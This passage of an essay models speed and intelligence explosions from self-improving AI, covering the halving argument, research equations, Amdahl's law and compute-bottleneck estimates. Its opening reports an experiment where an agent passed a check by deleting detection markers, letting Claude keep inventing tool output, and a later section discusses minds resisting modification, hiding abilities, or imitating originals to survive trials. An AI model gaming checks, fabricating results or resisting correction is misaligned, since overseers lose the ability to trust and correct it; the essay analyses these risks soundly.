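The cycle keeps whatever scores well, which may not be what its operators wanted. In a separate experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop Claude from pretending to use tools. Claude sometimes claimed to have run a program when it hadn't, and made up the output. To detect this, the researchers had the software add markers whenever a tool ran. If the markers appeared in Claude's own text, Claude was imitating a tool.

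One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating. Another scored a perfect 2 by removing the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The checker then had nothing to find, and Claude could keep inventing results.

Hiding the checking code made this kind of cheating less common. AIDE² also kept the scores it used for selection separate from those its agents could see. On programming tasks that weren't used for selection, the first AIDE² agent's code did well in an isolated speed test but lost its advantage in real use 55% of the time. This happened 32% of the time with the final agent and 39% with the human-built one. The improvement is encouraging because nobody had selected for it, but 32% is still high.

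A mind that tests changes on itself may also misjudge the results, because a change can affect its judgement. Some drugs, for example, make people think their ideas are brilliant, but the ideas seem worse when they read their notes the next day. An unmodified copy of the mind could judge the work instead, but only as long as it can understand what the modified mind has done.

Even honest tests miss small losses. Suppose each edit removes 0.1% of a mind's remaining patience, too little for one trial to detect. After 1,000 edits, the mind has only 37% of its original patience. At s = 1,000, it could complete 1,000 trials of one subjective year each in one clock year, so it might lose much of its patience before the people outside noticed.

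Comparing each version with the first as well as the previous one would help, because a test that can't detect a loss of 0.1% from one version to the next may easily detect an accumulated loss of 63%. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* also recommends checking that old abilities still work, keeping versions separate, and being able to return to an earlier one. These precautions protect only the qualities that someone thought to test. Anthropic is similarly concerned that if models build their own successors, the rare cases in which today's models act against their developers' intentions could become more frequent and harder to understand with each generation.

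### Changes a mind would refuse

A mind may also object to being changed. Most parents would refuse a pill that made them cleverer but indifferent to their children, because by their present standards the result would be worse. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine likewise can replace its goal only if it proves that the new goal is better according to the old one. This keeps the goal from drifting, but it also preserves any mistakes the designers made when they wrote it.

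The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine can't refuse changes, because a fixed program chooses the parent agents and runs the tests. A more capable mind that managed its own changes might reject many useful edits because it couldn't rule out an effect on its goals. It might change its tools and code freely but leave its weights alone, and so miss some of the largest possible gains. An emulated person might refuse to take part in trials because most of them end with someone deleting a copy. Shulman's superorganisms avoid this problem by using only minds that accept deletion.

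Operators could make the changes without the mind's agreement, but a mind that expected this would have a reason to hide what it could do. A modified copy might also imitate the original during the trial in order to survive. If the operators instead left the decision to the mind, it could protect its goals only by refusing changes whose effects it could foresee. For example, it would probably accept each of 1,000 edits that reduced its concern for honesty by 0.1%, because it would not foresee such small effects.

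## How speed could produce more speed

Even a mind that refuses all changes to its program can become faster, because its operators can run the same program on a faster computer. The speed explosion relies on this kind of improvement.

### The halving argument

Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that the researchers run on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two clock years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next two years of research take one clock year, the two after that take six months, and so on. The total time, 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … years, approaches 4. Computing speed would therefore pass any finite level before the end of the fourth year. A graph of speed against time would have a vertical asymptote at that date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

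Yudkowsky wrote the argument in this form in 1996. Hutter quotes it in full and credits the underlying law to Solomonoff. Hutter adds that if the argument is valid, Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computing power, in a sense predicts its own breakdown. The breakdown would be a huge acceleration rather than the slowdown people usually expect.

In Solomonoff's own equations, the researchers become more numerous instead of faster:

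dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = k × c

Here c is the size of the research community, x is the computing power a dollar buys, R is the yearly spending on artificial researchers, and k is a constant. Solomonoff chose k so that a community of the original size would double x every four years. Once there were as many artificial researchers as human ones, a doubling would take two years. He calculated that if one year's spending at the starting prices could buy as many artificial researchers as there were human ones, c would reach infinity after 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending it would take 11 years, and with a hundredth it would take 21.5, so a budget a hundred times smaller makes the wait less than five times as long.

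Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, replaced the steps of the halving argument with a smooth curve. He assumed that computing speed depends on how much subjective time, y, the researchers have spent. Since they run on the computers, that speed is also the rate at which their subjective time passes. In suitable units,

dy/dt = e^y

and the solution, y = −ln(C − t), goes to infinity when t reaches C. With a doubling every two subjective years, this happens after about 2.9 clock years instead of 4, because the researchers benefit from each small gain immediately and don't have to wait for a full doubling.

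Yudkowsky also proposed testing whether a loop is strong by giving the researchers a sudden improvement and seeing how much faster they produce the next one. He guessed that if Intel's human engineers had received sealed computers from ten years in the future, a doubling might have taken them 17 months instead of 18. If the engineers were themselves running on the chips, chips from six doublings ahead would make them 64 times as fast. A commenter objected that chip designers depend heavily on computers to simulate their designs. Yudkowsky may therefore have underestimated the speedup, but a person with a faster computer still thinks at s = 1.

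The halving argument depends on several assumptions:

- Every doubling takes the same amount of research as the one before.
- Research time alone produced the past doublings. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord points out that Moore's Law has also required growing amounts of labour and capital.
- Experiments, robots and factories speed up along with the researchers.
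- Better chips make each mind faster, even if they only do more calculations at once. This is more plausible for emulations than for language models.
- The researchers can move to the new computers as soon as they have finished the research.
- Speed stays well below any physical limit.

Yudkowsky again offered his version only as an illustration. He also considered a case in which chips stopped improving until the researchers had done another ten years of work. At s = 2, the stall would last five clock years. After ten doublings, at s = 1,024, it would last about three and a half days. An obstacle that takes a fixed amount of thought to overcome therefore causes a shorter delay the later it appears.

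An obstacle that takes a fixed amount of clock time is more serious. In the halving argument, the tenth doubling takes less than a day and a half and the twentieth takes two minutes, including the time to manufacture the new chips.

### How much faster each generation must be

Speed doesn't have to double each time for the total to be finite. Suppose the first generation of machines takes two years to design its successor, and every later generation has to do the same amount of research. The total time then depends on how quickly the generations speed up:

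| Speed of the nth generation compared with the first | Clock time for 10 generations | For 1,000 | For infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 20 years | 2,000 years | No limit |
| n times | 5.9 years | 15 years | No limit |
| n² times | 3.1 years | 3.3 years | 3.3 years |
| Doubles each time | 4.0 years | 4.0 years | 4 years |

If the nth generation is n times as fast as the first, the total time is 2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …) years. This sum grows slowly, reaching about 29 years after a million generations, but it has no upper limit.

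In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) assumed that computers add to the world's knowledge at a rate proportional to their total power. Knowledge then grows exponentially if that power is proportional to knowledge, but reaches a singularity if power is proportional to the square of knowledge. Power could grow with the square if better knowledge made each computer more powerful and also led people to build more of them.

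Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found that the line where the total time becomes finite lies just above the exponential case, though he had expected the region between these two cases to be tame. A speed of n × log n in generation n is still slightly too low, but n × (log n)² is high enough. Multiplying n × log n by log log n, and then by further logarithms of logarithms, gives speeds that come ever closer to the line without crossing it. Raising the last of these factors to any power above 1 crosses it. The thousandth generation would be about 6,900 times as fast as the first at n × log n, and about 48,000 times as fast at n × (log n)².

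Moravec doubted his original assumption that every discovery multiplies the effect of all the others, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. Hal Finney, a programmer on the same futurist mailing list as Yudkowsky, added that returns would diminish and that a growing number of computers would be hard to coordinate. Hanson thought the more serious problem was that exercises like Moravec's were attempts to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth.

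### The research equation

Economists already had an equation that included both of Finney's objections. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995, and recent models of AI research often start from it:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) sets how productive each one is. The exponent λ measures the stepping-on-toes effect. The new term, β (beta), measures the fishing-out effect, in which improvements tend to become harder to find after researchers have made the easy ones.

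Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ × L^λ × A^(−β). If β = 0, a fixed group of researchers improves technology by the same percentage every year. If β = 0.5, the growth rate falls to a tenth of its original value by the time technology is 100 times better. If β = 1, it falls to a hundredth, so the group adds the same absolute amount each year. For any β above 0, a fixed group can't sustain even exponential growth. Jones attributed the steady exponential growth of technology to a rising population.

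The equation behaves differently when technology produces the researchers. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, measured by how much research labour it supplies per unit of computing power, and let C be the computing power available. Then L = C × A. Substituting this into the research equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays constant, A grows exponentially when the exponent 1 + λ − β equals 1, which happens when λ equals β. If λ is greater than β, the extra researchers each improvement supplies more than make up for the greater difficulty of the next one, and A heads for a singularity. If λ is less than β, A's growth rate keeps falling. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the previous one.

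Human history contains a loop of this kind. Ord cites work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years the human population grew at a rate roughly proportional to its size. More people produced more ideas, which improved technology, and better technology could feed more people. A curve like that also reaches infinity at a definite date. The equation fit a very long period well, but it didn't account for people choosing to have fewer children, which slowed population growth in the second half of the twentieth century.

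### Faster researchers or more of them

In the term L = C × A, every gain in efficiency adds copies of the researchers. An operator could instead keep their number fixed and use each gain to run them faster. If the experiments and everything else in the loop speed up equally, the condition for runaway growth changes.

In subjective time, y, a fixed team makes progress according to the ordinary research equation:

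dA/dy = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The team's speed s is the number of subjective years in a clock year. If s rises in proportion to A, progress per clock year equals progress per subjective year multiplied by A, apart from a constant:

dA/dt ∝ A × A^(1−β) = A^(2−β)

The exponent is above 1 whenever β is below 1. λ no longer matters, because the team doesn't grow. Each doubling now takes 2^(β−1) times as long as the last. At β = 0 this factor is one half, as in the halving argument.

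The table compares the two uses of the same gains, assuming that the first doubling takes two years and λ = 0.6.

| β | Time to the singularity if gains go into speed | If gains go into copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 years | 5.9 years |
| 0.25 | 4.9 years | 9.3 years |
| 0.5 | 6.8 years | 30 years |
| 0.75 | 12.6 years | None, each doubling takes 11% longer |
| 1 | None, every doubling takes 2 years | None, each doubling takes 32% longer |
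| 1.25 | None, each doubling takes 19% longer | None, each doubling takes 57% longer |

If β lies between λ and 1, increasing speed produces a runaway loop, while adding copies produces a slowdown. If λ = 1, speed and copies produce a runaway loop under the same conditions, because a thousand copies then achieve as much as one mind at s = 1,000.

Operators could also split the gains. If every doubling were divided evenly, so that speed and the number of copies each rose by a factor of √2, growth would run away for β below (1 + λ)/2, or 0.8 in this example. For language models, communication delays between chips limit how much of the gain can go into speed.

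The advantage of speed shrinks if the computing power for experiments stays fixed. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) model research as depending on both thinking and experiments, with an exponent α (alpha) for the contribution of thinking. At their central values of α = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, making every researcher think 30 times faster multiplies the rate of progress by 30^0.5, or 5.5, while having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by 30^(0.5 × 0.6), or 2.8. In a loop of this kind, speed leads to runaway growth only if β is below α, and copies only if β is below λ × α. The condition for speed is stricter than β below 1, but easier to meet than the condition for copies.

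These equations do not account for machines that become better at research than any human. Ord describes the version with copies as an explosion of efficiency or labour, and treats it as something of a lower bound because AI systems could also use their research to become more intelligent.

### Improvement in rounds

The research equation treats improvement as continuous, but in practice it comes in steps, because an AI researcher can't run on a half-trained model or a half-built chip. Ord compares this to the howl that builds up when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps. Listeners barely notice steps that short, but the steps in AI research can be far longer.

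Suppose every round takes one year, no matter how good the researchers become. Then only ten rounds can finish in ten years. If each round makes a finite improvement, the total is also finite, however large the improvements are. A singularity requires infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time.

Ord states this as a theorem. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the generation times of successive rounds. The level of A has a singularity if and only if:

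- the generation times add up to a finite total, and
- the improvements add up to infinity.

He calls the requirement on time the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who asked how a runner could complete infinitely many stages of a race. The threshold is the same one Moravec found. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink too slowly to meet it, while times of 1/n^1.01 shrink just fast enough. The improvements can be tiny as long as their total grows without limit, but no amount of improvement per round makes up for generation times that shrink too slowly.

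Two of Ord's examples show that a singularity may have little to do with practical speed. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from A = 1, the first four rounds raise A to 2, then 8, then 2,048, then a number with 620 digits. This takes just over two years, yet the process has no singularity. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. A reaches infinity after about 100 years, but grows by only about 10 in the first ten years.

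We can't tell from doubling times which kind of process is under way. Suppose every round takes two years, and successive rounds multiply speed by 2, 4 and 16. The average time per doubling is two years in the first round, one year in the second and half a year in the third, as in the halving argument. But because the rounds have a fixed length, nothing special happens at year 4, when speed is 8 times its original value. At year 6 it is 128 times the original.

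Ord therefore thinks AI systems that improve AI would normally produce very fast growth without a singularity. Economic models built on the research equation hide this possibility, because any faster-than-exponential growth in these models leads to a singularity.

### A delay that never shrinks

The halving argument changes if each generation has a minimum length. Suppose three months of the first two-year doubling go to work that never gets faster, such as building and testing a chip. The other 21 months go to research, and that time halves with every doubling of speed. The nth doubling then takes 3 + 21/2^(n−1) months, so the doubling time approaches three months instead of zero.

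| Doubling | Speed afterwards | Time for this doubling, no floor | With the floor | Total time, no floor | With the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 24 months | 24 months | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 2nd | 4 | 12 months | 13.5 months | 3.0 years | 3.1 years |
| 3rd | 8 | 6 months | 8.3 months | 3.5 years | 3.8 years |
| 5th | 32 | 1.5 months | 4.3 months | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 10th | 1,024 | 1.4 days | 3.0 months | 4.0 years | 6.0 years |
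| 20th | about 1 million | 2 minutes | 3.0 months | 4.0 years | 8.5 years |

Ten doublings take about 6.0 years instead of 4.0, and each one after that takes about three months. Growth becomes exponential instead of reaching a singularity. But speed still increases 16-fold every year, compared with about 41% a year when the researchers were human. Reaching a billion times human speed, roughly the most that anyone has suggested for a brain emulation, would take about 30 doublings, or 11 years.

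The three-month floor hardly matters at the start, because it is a small part of two years. By the tenth doubling, it accounts for nearly all the time. Minds at s = 1,024 would do 1.75 subjective years of research in about 15 hours, then wait three months, or 256 subjective years.

They would presumably use the wait to improve the next design. If they could make it four or eight times as fast instead of twice as fast, each three-month round would achieve more than one doubling. Growth would again be faster than exponential, though by Ord's theorem there would still be no singularity. Whether they could do this depends on how much they can work out without seeing the results of the current round.

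Researchers may also be able to shorten the slow step. In a variant of their model, Davidson and Houlden assume that some of the improvements go towards training new AI systems faster. On their rough estimate, software has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles. If training time also has to halve, they assume it takes six doublings. The extra doubling slows the acceleration only slightly, and their results barely change.

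Ord agrees that researchers could shorten most loops by a substantial factor, but he expects each to reach some minimum length. He expects a loop that takes only seconds, such as an AI agent rewriting the software around itself, to run out of improvements quickly because it changes so little of what makes a good researcher. Even if Ord is right, Davidson and Houlden's assumption could hold for several rounds of faster training, then fail once software improvements can no longer shorten a run.

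### Ord's phases of an explosion

If each round improves A by a constant percentage and generation time has a floor, Ord expects an explosion to go through four phases:

1. Human researchers improve AI at a roughly exponential rate.
2. AI systems do more and more of the research. Generation times fall towards machine speeds, so the growth rate rises and growth is faster than exponential.
3. Generation times reach their minimum. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
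4. A approaches a ceiling and levels off.

In the worked example, growth is faster than exponential for roughly the first six years and then nearly exponential. The example has no fourth phase, because nothing in it limits speed. In practice, a ceiling could come from physics, the kind of chip or algorithm in use, or a lack of training data. Ord warns against assuming that an explosion would continue to the highest possible intelligence, since it could stop much lower.

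A's growth depends on what each round adds as well as on the delay. If each round added a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, A would grow only linearly once generation times reached their floor.

### Why early measurements cannot settle the outcome

In the worked example, the first three doublings take 24, 13.5 and 8.3 months. Without the floor, they would take 24, 12 and 6 months. Small errors in measuring speed could easily hide this difference, although only the series without the floor leads to a singularity, in the fourth year.

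Ord makes this point more generally. Whether a process has a singularity depends on the whole course of its improvement, and rapid growth later can make up for slow growth now. Measurements over a limited range therefore cannot confirm or rule out an explosion unless the same formula is assumed to keep holding. For example, if an AI system's abilities grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the research equation would suggest a singularity. But if the growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, there would never be one.

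Ord still counts such measurements as evidence. If researchers found that doubling A more than doubled its rate of improvement, that would make an explosion more likely, while a smaller increase would make it less likely. But measurements of AI ability are rough, and near the borderline a small error can reverse the prediction. Ord suggests also tracking how generation times change and how far they could fall. He thinks governments might require the leading AI companies to report these times, especially for the main training run and the later training in which a model practises on tasks with checkable answers.

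The distinction matters less for safety than for mathematics. Ord points out that if AI made research only ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring as much progress as a decade does at the human pace. That could be dangerous even though the growth curve would have the same shape as before.

### Whether faster minds become more intelligent

The halving argument requires later generations to be faster than the first, but not more intelligent. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, combined the speed explosion with an intelligence explosion by supposing that every two subjective years, a machine could design a successor twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. If this continued without limit, infinitely many generations would fit into four clock years, and both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level.

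Nearly all of the effect of this combination comes from speed. The 10% gains would add up to infinity over infinitely many rounds at any pace, but those rounds fit into four years only because each generation takes half as long as the last. After ten rounds, the machines would be 1,024 times as fast but only 2.6 times as intelligent. If each generation took at least three months, they would reach that point after six years, and their intelligence would then grow by about 46% a year.

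Chalmers uses "singularity" for Good's intelligence explosion, even if speed doesn't also explode and nothing goes to infinity.

It isn't clear what "10% more intelligent" means, because there is no agreed scale of intelligence. Hutter uses a formal measure that runs from 0 to 1, based on how well an agent would achieve goals across all possible environments. On that scale, intelligence can't keep increasing by 10% forever. Minds near the top would differ only in how fast they thought and what information they had. Hutter doubts that humans are already near the top but says he can't rule it out.

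A quantity can go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening, as with Hutter's rescaled chess score. Ord's example is the average time an AI system works before making a mistake. That average becomes infinite if the system stops making mistakes, even if its reliability has only risen from 99.9% to 100%. Similarly, a system with unlimited computing efficiency might solve every problem that has a clear test for the right answer but still be unable to do work whose quality is hard to check.

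These examples support Hutter's claim that a speed explosion need not be an intelligence explosion. He asks whether a program is more intelligent than another if it gives the same answers faster. It seems not to be if they answer only a single question. But the faster program can go on to other questions, which might include how to design a better mind.

The time the minds would have to think about that question depends on the floor. In the pure halving argument, each doubling takes two subjective years of research, so ten take 20. With three months of waiting in every round, a mind that thought throughout would have about 273 subjective years by the end of the tenth doubling and more than 1,000 by the end of the twelfth, about six and a half clock years from the start. The delay slows the growth of speed but leaves far more time to think at each speed. If human-level minds can design a more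 intelligent one with a few centuries of thought and little new information, they could do so at a lower speed than the pure halving argument suggests.

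## The steps that do not speed up with the mind

Minds at s = 1,000 would still depend on some steps that take as long as they do for human researchers. A chip would not arrive any sooner, for example, even if the minds had centuries of spare thinking time. Such steps could set the pace of self-improvement.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a project takes human researchers 100 days, of which they spend 90 thinking and 10 waiting for an experiment. A mind at s = 1,000 does the thinking in about two hours, but the experiment still takes 10 days. The project goes 9.9 times as fast, not 1,000 times. Amdahl's law gives the general result:

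overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (f + (1 − f)/s)

The same law limits the gains from extra copies. Here f is the share of the original time spent on steps that stay slow.

| Share of time that stays slow (f) | s = 10 | s = 1,000 | s = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.0× |
| 10% | 5.3× | 9.9× | 10.0× |
| 1% | 9.2× | 91× | 100× |
| 0.1% | 9.9× | 500× | 999× |

With f = 10%, raising s from 10 to 1,000 less than doubles the overall speed-up. At s = 1,000 the experiment takes up 99% of the project, so the mind would gain far more by shortening it than by thinking faster. If it cut the experiment to five days, the project would go almost 20 times as fast as with human researchers.

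The law assumes that the fast mind follows the same plan humans followed. But the mind could skip some experiments, shorten others, or start on something else while it waits. Most of the disagreement about slow steps is over how much it could change the plan in these ways.

### How long the slow steps take

Besides the delay in sending messages over long distances, the main slow steps are experiments, training runs, manufacturing and human decisions. The table gives typical round figures.

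| Step | Clock time | Subjective wait at s = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a small test model | 4 hours | 5 to 6 months |
| Getting a decision from a weekly meeting | Up to 1 week | Up to 19 years |
| Training a leading AI model | About 3 months | 250 years |
| Testing a crop for one growing season | About 4 months | 330 years |
| Putting new chip technology into factories and making a stock of chips | Many months | 500 years for every six months |
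| Following laboratory mice for their whole lives | 2 to 3 years | 2,000 to 3,000 years |
| Building a chip factory | Several years | 1,000 years for every year |

Some of these waits depend on nature and others on money. Money can't make a mouse age faster, but an AI company can finish a test sooner by buying more chips to run it on. For example, a test might need 1% of the computing used in a three-month training run on all the company's chips. The test would take three months on 1% of the chips, or about 22 hours on all of them. Either way, the company can run about 100 such tests in three months, so its computing power limits the number of tests more than the length of each one.

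### Three feedback loops

The delays also differ between the ways AI could improve AI. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three loops. In the software loop, AI systems find better training methods and data. In the chip technology loop, AI systems do the research now done at companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC, and existing factories make better chips. In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials, build the factories and run them.

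| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it keeps accelerating by itself | Room for improvement before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model, much less for fine-tuning | About 50% | About 10¹² times |
| Chip technology | Many months to refit factories and make chips | About 65% | About 10⁶ times |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | About 80% | About 10⁵ times, using energy captured on Earth |

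The last column refers to effective compute, the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. Forethought calls the chances and the limits very rough, and the chances do not account for regulation or conflict.

The software loop has the shortest delay but is the least likely to keep accelerating, because software improvements get harder to find, perhaps quickly enough to stop the loop. Acceleration is easier to sustain with robots that can build everything a robot needs, because twice as many robots can build twice as many new ones. Any improvement in their design then speeds up growth further, unless raw materials become scarce.

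Forethought expects AI to take over software research first, since it needs no physical work and AI companies can produce the training data themselves. Even if AI took over chip research on the same day, the software loop would get ahead, because it could complete three cycles before the first new chips arrived if those chips took nine months. One of Forethought's scenarios therefore begins with a rapid thousandfold improvement in software, after which progress slows and depends on the chip loops. In another, software and chip technology together are too weak to accelerate progress, so growth starts at about its 2020 to 2024 pace and robots eventually make it very fast.

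### Substituting thinking for computing power

In the software loop, the main dispute is about experiments. AI researchers learn what works by training models, and a million artificial researchers would have to share whatever chips the company had. Whether this limit prevents an intelligence explosion depends on how well extra thinking can make up for the experiments they can't run.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard economic formula for combining two inputs:

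research effort = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is the computing power available for research, L is the amount of thinking, and γ (gamma) sets the weight of each. The important number is σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 10% relative to the price of computing, a company with σ = 2 will use about 20% more computing per worker, while one with σ = 0.5 will use only about 5% more.

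When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough thinking can raise research effort to any level on a fixed set of chips. When it is below 1, they are complements, and effort has a ceiling. The table assumes equal weights for the two inputs and constant computing power.

| σ | Research speed with 1,000 times as much thinking | Ceiling with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0× | 2× |
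| 0.71 | 4.9× | 5.7× |
| 0.83 | 10× | 32× |
| 0.91 | 18× | 1,024× |
| 1 | 32× | None |
| 2.58 | 330× | None |

The first row is Amdahl's law with f = 50%. At σ = 0.5 the formula reduces to Amdahl's law, with γ in place of f and the increase in thinking in place of s. Higher values of σ describe researchers who can change their plans to rely more on whichever input is plentiful.

Whitfill and Wu also work out when self-improvement on fixed hardware leads to runaway growth in each case, using the stepping-on-toes effect λ and the fishing-out effect β. If σ is above 1, growth runs away whenever β is less than λ, the same condition as when research needs no experiments. If σ is exactly 1, β has to be less than λ × (1 − γ), as in Davidson and Houlden's model. If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, meaning that each improvement makes the next one easier to find. A fixed team of humans could then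 start an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

### Two estimates from the same companies

To estimate σ, they collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave 27 yearly observations. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. They compared the change in relative prices with the change in computing per employee and got σ = 2.58, which makes thinking and computing strong substitutes.

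The second version of the formula allows for the growth of the models. Results from small models may not carry over to large ones, so researchers may need a certain number of tests close to full size. This version replaces computing power with the number of such tests, calculated as research computing divided by the computing used for training. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The formula doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At σ = 0, extra thinking achieves nothing without more full-sized tests.

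The results disagree because the two versions measure the price of computing differently. The companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing. The first version uses the price of a single calculation, which fell, so the companies seem to have been switching to the cheaper input, as they would if computing could replace labor. The second version uses the price of a full-sized test, which rose faster than wages because tests needed so many more calculations each year. By that measure, the companies were spending a growing share on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't replace it with labor.

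Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third as large as training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the second version, because it implies that the number of full-sized tests never changed. It also puts training computing on both sides of the equation, which may have helped push the estimate towards zero.

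Even the figure of one third is doubtful. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. By that estimate, experiments used nine times as much computing as final training, although the estimate and the one-third figure may be based on different definitions of experiments. An error in the ratio would matter little if the ratio had stayed constant for ten years, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

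Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote that paper, which describes their earlier findings as inconclusive. It suggests that AI companies could settle the matter by giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing. Since this would be expensive, the companies could use AI labour in place of human labour, or ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

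The middle case may be enough to stop an explosion. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* assumes σ = 1 and gives computing two-thirds of the weight. The return to extra thinking then falls to about a third of what it would otherwise be, below the level an explosion needs. This dispute was still open in October 2026, when *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* noted that a shortage of computing for experiments could hold back progress, but did not model this.

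### Cheaper experiments

Before anyone had estimated σ for AI companies, Epoch AI illustrated the pessimistic case with American manufacturing, where σ for labour and machinery is about 0.7. At that value, unlimited thinking would make AI research only about six times as fast. Tom Davidson replies in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that factories are a poor guide.

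Economists estimate σ from cases in which the ratio of workers to machines changes about twofold, while an explosion would change the ratio of thinking to computing many thousandfold. Their data also show what happens when a factory gets more workers, but not what happens when its workers start to think faster. And σ tends to be higher in studies that cover longer periods, perhaps because companies eventually redesign their methods around the input they have most of. Such a redesign can take years in a factory, but Davidson thinks fast minds could do it in days or weeks.

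He expects a high σ mainly because lower values imply ceilings on research speed that seem too low. After asking AI researchers what they could do with unlimited help, he finds a ceiling below 10 times the present speed implausible and one below 30 times doubtful. He therefore puts σ between about 0.83 and 1. In that range, he expects computing to matter little at first but a great deal once thinking has grown about 100,000-fold. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year. These figures are judgements, and someone who thinks AI research could speed up only fivefold can use the same formula to reach the opposite conclusion.

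Davidson also argues that a company can run more experiments without more computing power. If its software becomes twice as efficient, it can run twice as many tests of models at a given level of ability. A sceptic can answer that the best models grow too, so the number of near-full-sized tests stays the same. Davidson replies that this number fell over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, yet algorithms kept improving. That is good evidence against σ = 0, though researchers during that decade could still check their small tests against ever larger models.

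Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from small test models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. If tests of that size were always enough, a company could run 1,000 of them in the three months that one full training run takes, each using all its chips for about two hours. Artificial researchers could also find bugs in a test before running it and stop it as soon as the result was clear. They could spend more time on prompts and fine-tuning, which need less computation.

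Eth and Davidson estimate that each doubling of research effort produces between one and four doublings of software quality, but they lower this to between half a doubling and two to account for fixed hardware. An explosion requires more than one doubling of quality for each doubling of effort. New hardware may have given past researchers easy discoveries, because each increase in computing scale let them try methods that nobody had been able to try before. Researchers with a fixed set of chips would have to keep searching at the same scale.

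### Shorter training runs

Researchers could also shorten the training runs. Eth and Davidson suppose that the first run takes two months and that researchers then make training 30 times as efficient. The researchers could use the whole gain to train a more capable model in the same two months, or they could use a factor of 3 to cut the run to about 20 days and the remaining factor of 10 to improve the model.

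The length of today's training runs is partly a business decision. A company weighs the value of having the model sooner against the price of the extra chips needed to train it faster. If models became obsolete within weeks, shorter runs would be worth more, and companies would probably accept some loss of quality to get them. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would delay an explosion rather than prevent it, although Ord expects runs to reach some minimum length.

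### Kelly's objection

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of the magazine *Wired*, made a more general objection in his 2008 essay *Thinkism*, his word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In his view, nobody, however intelligent, could work out how to prolong human life just by reading all the existing research and thinking about it, because the research doesn't contain the answer. Someone has to do experiments and build things that fail, and the speed of that work depends on how long physical processes take.

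In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore (2011) accepts that some experiments may be like pregnancy, which nine women can't complete in one month, but argues that the length of many others depends on how clever the experimenter is. For example, an engineer studying how chips form might wait for a silicon crystal to grow, while a better engineer might get the same information from a tiny, much faster experiment.

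Loosemore also argues from how laboratories work today. Companies complain that good scientists are scarce and expensive, but not that nature is too slow. If they had twice as many scientists, some would surely invent faster experiments. He finds it hard to believe that experiments already run at their maximum speed, because laboratories would have had to reach two unrelated limits at the same time.

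This is a good reason to expect faster experiments, but it doesn't show how much faster they would be. Suppose thinking takes 80% of a project's time and experiments take 20%. The laboratory's managers could rightly complain about a shortage of scientists, but by Amdahl's law, even infinitely fast scientists would speed up the work only fivefold unless they also shortened the experiments. A thousandfold speedup would require experiments to become at least 200 times faster, and Loosemore gives no evidence for anything close to that.

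### An ageing drug and a software fault

The search for a drug that makes mice live longer is a hard case for Loosemore, because the experiment has to measure how long the mice live. If human researchers need six rounds to find a good drug, and each round takes six months of thinking and three years of testing, the whole search takes 21 years. At s = 1,000 the thinking takes about a day in total, but the tests still take 18 years, so the search is only about 1.2 times as fast.

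A fast mind would have other ways to save time:

- It could study every published result on each candidate and choose better ones, and so perhaps need two rounds instead of six.
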